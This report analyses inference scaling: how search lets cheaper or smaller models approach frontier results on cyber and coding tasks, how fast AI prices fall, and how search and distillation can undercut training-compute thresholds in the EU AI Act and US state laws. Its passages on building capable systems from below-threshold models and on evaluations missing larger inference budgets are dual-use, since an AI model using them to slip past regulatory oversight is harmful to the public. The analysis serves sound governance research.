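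AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which the institute and the testing company Irregular let models work much longer than evaluators usually allow. AISI's limit was 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at that limit cost about $10.

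Because of this relationship, a weaker model needs many times more tokens to catch up by search alone. AISI's example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 5.4 points per doubling, so closing a 20-point gap would take about 13 times as many tokens, even if the stronger model's token use stayed the same.

Weaker models gained less from larger budgets. AISI and Irregular found that older models improved less than newer ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the difference with a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon from about 2 hours to 14 for the strongest models, and from 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model.

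Both models gained by a factor of six or seven, so extra tokens left their ratio almost unchanged while the gap between them grew from just over 1 hour to 10 hours. The weaker model with 50 million tokens overtook the stronger one with 2.5 million, but this compares a model that searches with one that barely does, much like the mathematics comparisons in which a small model beat a large model's single answer.

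AISI also runs a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With 100 million, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of its ten runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving before it reached the token limit, so more tokens would probably have helped it little.

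Prices differ far more than these scores do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. A user could run DeepSeek 71 times for the price of one Opus run. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50.

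On the long test, though, DeepSeek's average run didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5's. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether such stalls come from a lack of cyber skill or from difficulty with long tasks in general. Making 71 attempts would help if the runs vary a lot, but not if they all fail at the same step.

The evidence that stronger models make better use of extra tokens is fairly consistent. But like the earlier comparisons across released models, it doesn't isolate the effect of size, and the open-weight models here are not small.

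### AISLE's test of small models

When Anthropic presented Mythos Preview, it showcased vulnerabilities that the model had found in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model. Within two days, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that cheap open-weight models could recognise much of what Anthropic had showcased. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company that sells AI systems for finding and repairing such flaws. His conclusion that the surrounding system matters more than the model also supports the case for AISLE's product.

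Fort showed each model the function that contained the flaw, with some background on how the surrounding software worked and sometimes a hint about what to consider. The models answered in a single call, with no tools and no access to the rest of the code. All eight recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the small gpt-oss-20b. Only gpt-oss-120b fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Kimi K2 explained it in part, and Qwen3-32B declared the code safe.

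The article's original test for false alarms used different code, a short harmless program that looks unsafe. gpt-oss-20b did better than many larger models on that test. After publication, a reader named Chase Brower gave the model the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw.

Fort then ran six of the models three times each on both the original and the repaired code. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. Three of the models were wrong in every run on the repaired code, so their success on the original is weak evidence that they could tell safe code from unsafe code.

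Commenters in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that picking out the function for the models had already removed much of the difficulty, and they pointed to the 12 false alarms. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* also stressed that the models were told where to look and had hints about the flaw.

Fort had acknowledged most of this in the article, where he called the results an upper bound on how the models would perform in an autonomous scan. He also argued that a good system would pick out suspicious functions automatically. In comments on the essay, he distinguished these "toy experiments" from AISLE's discoveries in real software, for which the company cites public credits. But AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record doesn't show that small models could have made those discoveries.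 The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second replication, by Vidoc Security, but it used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, neither of which is a small open model.

### Finding a flaw in a whole code base

Reading a whole code base with a small model costs very little. At ten tokens per line, 438,000 lines come to about 4.4 million tokens. That costs 48 cents at the $0.11 per million tokens that Fort gives for gpt-oss-20b. Most of the cost comes from following up on what the model reports.

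The same code contains 8,760 passages of 50 lines. If the model raises a false alarm on 1% of them, there are 88 to check, which costs $88 at $1 per check. At two-thirds, the six models' false-alarm rate on the repaired function, there are 5,840 to check, at a cost of $5,840. That rate is surely too high for ordinary code, since the repaired function closely resembles a flawed one, but even a low rate makes checking the alarms much more expensive than having the model read the code. This is the same problem as with imperfect verifiers, except that the false positives come from thousands of harmless passages instead of wrong answers.

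Some flaws also depend on how distant parts of a program interact. The 8,760 passages form about 38 million pairs, and reading every pair would cost around $4,200 even at the small model's price. An agent has to decide which connections to follow, a step that is skipped when a model is given only one preselected function.

The best direct test of such a search uses ordinary bugs. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took old versions of 20 software projects and asked agents to find 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When an agent had to inspect a whole project in one session, it found under 1% of them. Splitting the inspection into 740 passes raised the share found roughly tenfold. Each pass covered a small group of files but gave the agent access to the rest.

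Cheaper models did very well for their price with this system. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna is cheaper than its GPT-5.6 Sol, and users can set how long each model reasons.

| Model and reasoning effort | Cost of one full search | Known bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | $15 | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | $73 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | $131 | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | $276 | 11.4% |
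| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | $678 | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | $1,185 | 20.8% |

Luna at its highest setting found slightly more than Sol at medium, at a fifth of the cost. This supports Fort's view that a good system can make cheap models useful for search. However, the system relied on a frontier model, Claude Opus 5, to write the description of each project that every agent received. Most of the results also come from a single run.

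False alarms were less of a problem than in AISLE's test. At most 8.1% of any model's reports matched a bug on the list, but most of the others were real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. A panel of AI judges, which tried to demonstrate each bug by running the code, confirmed 84% of the unlisted reports it examined. Human graders agreed with the panel on 93% of the reports where both reached a verdict. Even so, if 15% of Luna's 6,636 reports were wrong, someone would have to weed out about 1,000 false alarms.

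Only Sol at high effort found more than a fifth of the known bugs. Nine full searches with Luna would cost about the same, but Luna's runs tend to find the same bugs, so later searches would add less than the first. Paina and colleagues did not test whether the nine searches together would find more than Sol.

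## How fast and how cheaply capabilities reach more people

In the bug searches, GPT-5.6 Luna found about as many known bugs as GPT-5.6 Sol at a fifth of the cost. Savings like that let people use a capability they couldn't afford before. How many people gain access, and how soon, depends on the cost of obtaining a good enough model and of running it for each question.

### The access effect and the performance effect

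Pilz and colleagues describe how the cost of getting a model changes for three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier. Secondary actors, such as big companies that add AI tools to their products, spend a good deal without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors, such as academics and hobbyists, can afford very little. For simplicity, they assume that each group has a fixed budget and can use only the models it trains itself.

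As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, large investors are the first to train a model with a new capability. After more improvement, secondary actors can afford to train one too, and eventually so can compute-limited actors. This is the access effect, and it can be quick. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same improvements let large investors train a better model for the same money, which is the performance effect, so they have newer capabilities by the time hobbyists get the old one.

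The value of the lead depends on the task. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left almost no room for improvement. Followers catch up when performance nears a ceiling like this, because the access effect continues while the performance effect fades. In algorithmic trading, a tiny advantage over rivals can bring most of the profit, so the leaders may keep winning with a model that is only slightly better.

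Someone who can't get a model with a given capability may still reach it by spending more on each question to search with a weaker model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord offers a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of extra inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute. By that rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 27 times as much inference compute to perform as well, and one with a hundredth needs about 720 times as much. Ord warns against relying on the formula too heavily, and the formula leaves out the plateaus that most search methods reach. Where the rule holds, search brings the access effect forward, but the small actor has to pay for the extra inference compute on every question.

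Leading developers can use inference-time search too. By the same rule, using 100 times the normal inference compute on the best model is worth 25 times as much training compute. Ord cites fivefold yearly growth in training compute between 2020 and 2024, and at that rate the developer would need two years to get the same gain from training alone. If everyone increases inference compute by the same factor, the gap between leaders and followers stays the same. But if the leader can use 1,000 times the normal inference compute and the follower only ten times, the gap widens by the equivalent of another 1.4 orders of magnitude of training compute.

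Search also creates a gap between people who use the same model. Ord points out that OpenAI charges ten times as much for access to the versions that use the most inference compute. Two people can download identical weights and get very different results if only one can pay for a thousand attempts. This gap matters less when scores are near a ceiling. With search, Qwen2.5 models of very different sizes all scored about 91% on MATH-500.

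### How long other models take to catch up

The quickest way to get a capability is to download a model that someone else trained. Researchers measure this route's lag as the time between a frontier model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis in which open-weight models trailed the frontier by a few months to a year. That analysis covers open-weight models of any size, and the strongest ones need far more memory than a home computer has. For models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives a lag of a year or less on four measures of performance. That 2025 estimate may not describe the small models of late 2026.

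AISI puts two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, but the gap varies a lot between tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on some short tasks but did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5 on the long network attack.

A model that catches up on a benchmark may also be less useful than its score suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, in November 2026 the organisation tried six models, including the two that score highest on its capability index, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, so an open-weight model that matches one of those two on a benchmark still can't do that work.

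The lag shows when the weights become available, which may be well before most people can afford to use them. If a result costs $50,000 and the price falls tenfold a year, it still costs about $23,000 after four months. Anyone could download the model by then, but few could afford to get that result from it.

### Who pays for inference

Ord argues that an open-weight model that needs a great deal of inference compute is worth less to its users than an equally capable one that answers at once. The developer pays for training once, and everyone who downloads the model gets the resulting capability for nothing, but users have to pay for search every time they ask a question.

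Ord applies the same reasoning to the theft of model weights, in a scenario where the training compute of frontier models stops growing while developers use 100 times as much inference compute. The thief saves only the cost of training, which falls by a factor of about four each year for a model of a given quality, according to estimates Ord cites. The thief still has to pay for all the inference needed to use the model as widely as its developer does.

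In the Forethought version, from February 2025, Ord expected open-weight models to become "much less valuable" to their users and also less dangerous. By October he had softened this to "somewhat" and added an exception for someone who wants high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to make a chemical or biological weapon, and so doesn't have to pay for inference on a large scale. Enough search also gives that person more models to choose from.

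Heavy search also limits how many people a new model can serve. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. If capacity for agentic inference kept growing 4.6-fold a year, three years of growth would make up for about a hundredfold increase in compute per task.

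Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly by a factor of five to ten a year. It replies to a later essay by Ord, which argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer outputs useful and so leaves users with a lasting cost. Epoch AI agrees that inference costs money every time, but disputes that the cost lasts. The price falls because developers distil large models into smaller ones, reduce the compute used per token, and train models to reason more concisely, while each new generation of chips makes computation cheaper.

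The clearest example comes from FrontierMath, where o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only by a factor of about three because each token was nearly three times as expensive. A threefold fall over eight months is equivalent to about fivefold over a year, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

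Epoch AI also gives reasons why the fall might slow. Models below some size may be too small for general work as agents, however well a developer distils them, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle. Distilled models also tend to do particularly well on benchmarks, so the measured cost could be falling faster than the cost of useful work.

The reply limits Ord's point to new capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose by 3 to 18 times a year, while the price of a fixed level of performance fell by 5 to 10 times. People who always want the best answer available face the rising cost that worries Ord, while those who would be satisfied with the best answer of two years ago benefit from the falling price.

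The rising cost may be less of a barrier than it looks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs are rising because models are doing longer tasks. On tasks that frontier models complete half the time, they cost roughly 3% as much as people do, and this share hasn't grown as the models have improved. At that ratio, a $50,000 result would replace about $1.7 million of human work, so a company might gladly pay for it, although a student couldn't afford it.

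### How fast prices fall

Estimates of the price trend differ by far more than five against ten. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers count.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest cost per question at a fixed score, on five benchmarks | Since 2023 | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5–10× |
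| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | The same for open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | 2024 to 2025 | About 3× |
| Zhu | List price per token at equal capability, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× |

The highest figure comes from a report that Epoch AI published in September 2026. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the report tracks the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date and counts the tokens the model used. A score equivalent to 81% on GPQA cost $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 per question. Users save less because they don't switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears.

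Prices fall fastest while a capability is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the report found that prices fell by an average of 66% a quarter when a model first reached a given score, slowing to 32% a quarter after two years. At those rates, prices would fall by a factor of 75 a year at first and about five a year later. This may be because the first company to offer a capability can charge extra until competitors arrive, though the report doesn't test this explanation.

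Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year among models with the highest GPQA scores, but only 1.7 among those with the lowest. Their range of five to ten covers only models that had a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. With all models included, prices fell almost half as fast. They had only 21 prices for software engineering, so that estimate is much less certain than the ones for science and mathematics.

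Open-weight models help separate the causes of falling AI prices. Anyone can run one and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the price of open-weight models still falls about threefold a year because of better algorithms, which here include better training data and distillation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the GPQA figure as 3.22 times, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. The rest of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips and from companies accepting lower profits. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a computer they already own benefits mainly from the better algorithms.

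*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in prices. Its index tracks the market-wide price per token at a given level of capability, using more than 21,000 list prices and a capability score for each model estimated from public benchmarks. The index fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the total fall came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the index, and there was no fall from January to July 2026.

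Price per token misses any saving from using fewer tokens, which accounted for the entire saving in the FrontierMath example, and any extra cost from longer reasoning. Price per completed task would be a better measure, but Zhu's data can't show whether it rose or fell. The token counts come from a single set of measurements in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they can't test the thirteenfold estimate. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper for lack of support.

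A reasonable guess is that the price of reaching a known score falls by a factor of five to ten a year for buyers who look for the cheapest option. Even Zhu's rate may be optimistic for a business that stays with one supplier and buys tokens at list price. The prices of models already on sale fell only 7% a year, so most of the gain goes to buyers who switch.

### A result that costs $50,000

Epoch AI gives the example of the first AI system able to build a perfect copy of the web interface for a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the copy costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A modest research grant can already cover one such result. Buying 10,000 such results would cost $500 million today, and the cost over the next two years depends heavily on how fast the price falls.

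| Yearly fall in price | One result after two years | 10,000 results after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× (Zhu) | $18,000 | $180 million |
| 3.2× (algorithms only, on GPQA) | $4,800 | $48 million |
| 5× | $2,000 | $20 million |
| 10× | $500 | $5 million |
| 13× (Epoch AI) | $300 | $3 million |

If prices fall tenfold a year, the single result goes from something a university department could buy to something an individual could buy. A medium-sized company could consider buying the 10,000 results, which only a very large company or a government could have considered before. At Zhu's rate, both prices fall much less.

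On the same figures, someone with a fixed budget of $50,000 can get one result without waiting. Each tenfold increase in the number of results needed adds one year to the wait if prices fall tenfold a year, or 1.4 years if they fall fivefold. For 10,000 results, the wait is four years at the faster rate and nearly six at the slower one.

A buyer who needs many results could instead pay for a larger model. If a developer could spend $100 million to train a model that gives the same result for $50, search with the smaller model, at $50,000 per result, would be cheaper for up to about 2,000 results. For 10,000 results, search would cost $500 million, while the larger model would cost $100.5 million, including training.

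If inference becomes ten times cheaper each year for both models, and training four times cheaper (the rate Ord cites), then in two years training the larger model would cost about $6.3 million, and search would be cheaper for up to roughly 12,500 results. A buyer who needs 10,000 results would pay $5 million for search, or slightly more for the larger model. Heavy search with a small model now mostly suits people with few questions, but it would gradually become practical for larger users too if inference gets cheaper faster than training does.

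### Who gains first

The leading developers gain first, because they have both the best models and the chips to search with them. Organisations with a few valuable questions and an easy way to check the answers gain next, such as a mathematics department with a proof checker or an engineering firm that can test a design in simulation.

Inference benefits many more people when its results can be copied. If a search finds a proof or a software fix, everyone can then use it without paying for another search. A tutor or customer service agent needs new inference for every person it helps. The world could therefore gain a good deal from proofs that cost $50,000 each, even if almost nobody could afford tutoring at that price.

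Some research is already cheap enough for volunteers. The maintainers of an open-source project could easily afford the $15 bug search with Luna, but they would still have to find time to sort out the false alarms.

People who run models on their own machines get frontier performance up to a year late, going by Epoch AI's 2025 figures. But they can work offline and keep confidential documents on those machines, and no company can raise the price or withdraw the model. For them, the main drawback of search is the time it takes. A computer generating 50 tokens a second would need ten days to produce the 43 million tokens that o4-mini used on FrontierMath, and little more than a day to produce the 5 million that GPT-5.2 used. Running attempts in parallel can shorten this considerably.

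Small companies benefit from a choice of suppliers. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered most of the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models were the most accurate. In 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that falling prices give customers little reason to stay with one provider. This helps businesses that buy AI services but hurts those that sell them.

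Ord thinks that heavy search could also help smaller AI companies compete. AI companies now pay a lot to train a model and little to serve each extra customer, which favours a few large firms. If serving customers makes up more of the cost, large firms have less of an advantage. They may still get their chips more cheaply, so the benefit to smaller companies seems less certain than the benefit to customers.

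Cheap inference doesn't guarantee wide use, especially in poorer countries. According to the Hindustan Times column, the value of inference to an economy also depends on institutions, infrastructure and skills. A health service that wants to help millions of patients is also among the users that must wait longest for the price to fall.

The distinction between one result and many also applies to misuse. Personalised fraud needs new messages for every victim, so heavy search adds to the cost each time. A working attack on widely used software takes one search, and the attacker can then reuse it against many targets. The attacker can also check it easily by running it, so finding such an attack is one of the tasks where a smaller model with search has its best chance.

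Ord's example of chemical and biological weapons fits the one-off pattern less well. An attacker might need only a few answers, but wrong instructions can look convincing, and testing them would take materials, equipment and skill. Generating more answers doesn't solve that problem. A more capable model could still be dangerous here, but search adds less to the danger than it does for software attacks.

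Legitimate users often get a head start. They can buy access to a new model as soon as the developer offers it, while the developer can refuse or block people who try to misuse it. Those people may have to wait for an open-weight model, which takes four to seven months on AISI's figures for cyber tasks. The head start shrinks if the developer's safeguards fail, and most legitimate users lose it if the developer restricts the model to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

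Pilz and colleagues suggest using that time for defence, since the leading developers have better models than most attackers and more compute to run them. Even if model performance is near a ceiling, these developers could run many more copies than attackers could. Whether this is enough depends on how much harder it is to defend than to attack. Defenders have to find nearly all the serious flaws, because an attacker needs only one. But each repair protects everyone who installs it, and defenders who search with the better model for a few months before attackers have anything comparable could fix many of the flaws that a cheaper model would later find.

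## Laws and proposals that rest on training compute

Defenders can only use a head start if somebody finds out what a new model can do before it spreads. Several laws use training compute to decide which models a developer must test or report to a government. These laws work less well if search lets a model trained with little compute do what one trained with much more can, because regulators may never look at the low-compute model.

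### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, list several reasons for lawmakers to use training compute. Every developer needs compute, and it can be measured objectively. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and regulators can verify it afterwards. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. Frontier training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high enough threshold exempts universities, small companies and individual researchers.

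The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give another practical reason for using training compute. It combines a model's size and its amount of training data into one number, so lawmakers need to set only one threshold. The Commission still calls it "an imperfect proxy" for capability and may add benchmarks later.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first training-compute threshold, at 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature used the same number in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. As Pistillo and colleagues describe, the final version of the bill covered only models whose training compute cost over $100 million and models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million.

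### The European Union's line at 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the text as of 27 July 2026 keeps this threshold (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Since 2 August, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

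A developer must estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must supply evidence. It can't avoid the classification by citing safeguards.

The Commission's rules on what counts towards the total matter a great deal for small models:

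| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other training of the model itself | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training any existing weights that the developer builds on | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Safety tests and failed experiments |

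If a developer generates 100 solutions and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. Compute that users use for search after release does not count, because the Act covers only methods that improve a model before deployment. The count also excludes the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher, which can be large. Training DeepSeek-R1 took nearly 900 times as much compute as fine-tuning the Qwen model distilled from it.

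Someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original figure is unknown and the model has no systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²². Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's outputs took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, an eighth of even that fallback limit, and greatly raised the model's reasoning scores. Someone who downloads a model and only runs a search with it hasn't modified it.

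The Commission can designate a model below the training-compute threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* gives the number of parameters, data set size, training compute and the kinds of input and output as examples. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

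### State laws and a proposed international limit

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

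New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The version passed in June also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. The Qwen distillation would cost far less than that. At the chip speed and utilisation that the European Commission uses in its examples, it would take about 2,200 hours on a single H100, or roughly $7,000 at $3 an hour.

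MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes much lower compute thresholds, as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the agreement would require declaration, approval and oversight of training runs above 10²² FLOP. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training after the main run) above 10²³ FLOP.

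| Rule or proposal | Line in operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²² | Declaration, approval and oversight |
| MIRI, post-training only | 10²³ | Prohibition |
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Model normally counts as general-purpose, with documentation and copyright duties |
| MIRI | 10²⁴ | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reporting, with more duties for large companies |
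| New York RAISE Act, as passed | 10²⁶, plus a minimum cost | Safety plans and incident reporting |

If counted as a separate run, the Qwen distillation would fall below every threshold in the table, including the one at which MIRI would ask for a declaration.

### The argument that search breaks the line

In the February 2025 Forethought version of his essay, Ord wrote that rapid growth in inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. (His rule of thumb gives 10^26.8, which he rounds up.) The extra inference might be affordable only for a few important tasks, but on those tasks a model not covered by the thresholds would perform like one far above them.

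Ord also does not think that lawmakers can simply add inference compute to the training total. Doing so would turn a rule about dangerous models into a rule about dangerous uses of models. The same model file would be legal on one person's laptop and restricted in another person's data centre, so a regulator would have to monitor how people run it.

Ord acknowledged that many search techniques reach plateaus, and that a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. He expected the plateaus to recede, because OpenAI's o3 had made good use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But those are different models, and part of the improvement came from better training. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a single fixed model can make good use of 10,000 times as much inference compute.

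By October 2025, Ord had changed "derail" to "potentially undermine". The weaker wording fits the evidence better because the trade-off between training and inference compute depends heavily on the task.

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), extends the argument from thresholds to the rest of AI oversight. The paper describes three gaps:

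- **Threshold decoupling.** A developer can combine a model below the line with long inference and reach frontier capability without the stricter duties.
- **Evaluation staleness.** A safety test at one inference budget doesn't show what the model can do when a user later gives it more.
- **Reasoning opacity.** Outside auditors can't see the hidden reasoning of closed models, and reasoning that is visible doesn't always reflect what determined the answer.

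The paper's main example of decoupling is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of the EU's threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that a model below the threshold can be near the frontier, but weaker evidence about search, because DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning came from extra training that the EU would count. The paper also cites a result in which a small model beat one 14 times larger, but that result held mostly for easier questions and low expected use.

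Caparelli Piochi adds that agents widen all three gaps, since one task can involve hundreds of model calls, and that total inference compute can far exceed training compute, though the latter is true only across many tasks. A task with five hundred calls of 20,000 tokens each, using DeepSeek-R1's 37 billion active parameters, takes 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly one five-millionth of the model's training compute.

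*The Inference Gap* proposes a reform for each gap. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call, and auditors would check this against signed technical specifications and logs. Evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum. In high-risk applications, developers would keep full logs of the model's reasoning for auditors. The paper presents these reforms as technical additions to existing rules and says they need no research breakthrough.

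The budget declaration limits each call but not the number of calls. Most of the search methods in the mathematics and coding experiments call a model hundreds of times, and a user could get around the limit by doing this with a model whose declared budget is small. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that the declaration works only where the developer runs the model, so open-weight models would need a statement in their documentation instead, and that the reforms don't cover distillation. The main example of the problem, DeepSeek-R1, is an open-weight model, so a declaration by its developer wouldn't restrict anyone who downloads it.

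### A 10²⁴ FLOP model with search

How serious the objection is for the EU depends on how much inference a model below the threshold needs to match a larger one. The table applies the exchange rates from earlier sections to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. It shows how many tokens that model would have to generate for each token in a larger model's answer, using the square-root rule to convert compute to tokens where necessary.

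| Exchange rate from | Task | To match a 10²⁵ model | To match a 10²⁷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | General rule of thumb | 27 | 19,000 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Longer reasoning on GPQA | 14 | Not measured |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, ten answers checked | Programming | 90 | Outside the efficient range |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, every answer checked | Programming | 320 on average | 32 million |

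Suppose the larger model writes 1,000 tokens and the smaller one costs $1 per million tokens. Matching the 10²⁵ model would then cost between 1 and 32 cents per question, which almost anyone could pay. Matching the 10²⁷ model would cost $19 by Ord's rule and $32,000 by the last row of the table. Closing a gap of one order of magnitude is therefore cheap at any of these rates, but the estimated cost of closing a gap of three varies by a factor of more than a thousand.

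OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, trained with about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is even closer to the threshold. By Ord's rule, it needs less than three times its normal inference compute to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Switching from a low to a high reasoning setting may increase inference compute by more than that.

Whether the jump to 10²⁷ succeeds depends more on the task than on the price. It has a reasonable chance only where a machine can check every answer, as with formal proofs, well-tested code and capture-the-flag challenges. Even there, the estimate is an uncertain extrapolation, and the checks have to be extremely good. If a set of tests passes one wrong program in a million, about 32 wrong programs will pass in 32 million attempts. The user won't know which of the accepted programs is right, a problem that a proof checker avoids.

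Search improves answers much less on questions that depend on knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, so the training-compute threshold is a better guide to a model's capabilities there than it is for finding software flaws.

A model below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has already outscored one above it. Llama-3.2-3B (trained with about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP) scored higher on MATH-500 with search than Llama-3.1-405B (about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) did with a single answer per problem. The search also required a verifier model, but even the largest one in the study probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Because the EU counts training compute separately for each model, a developer could build such a system entirely from models below the threshold.

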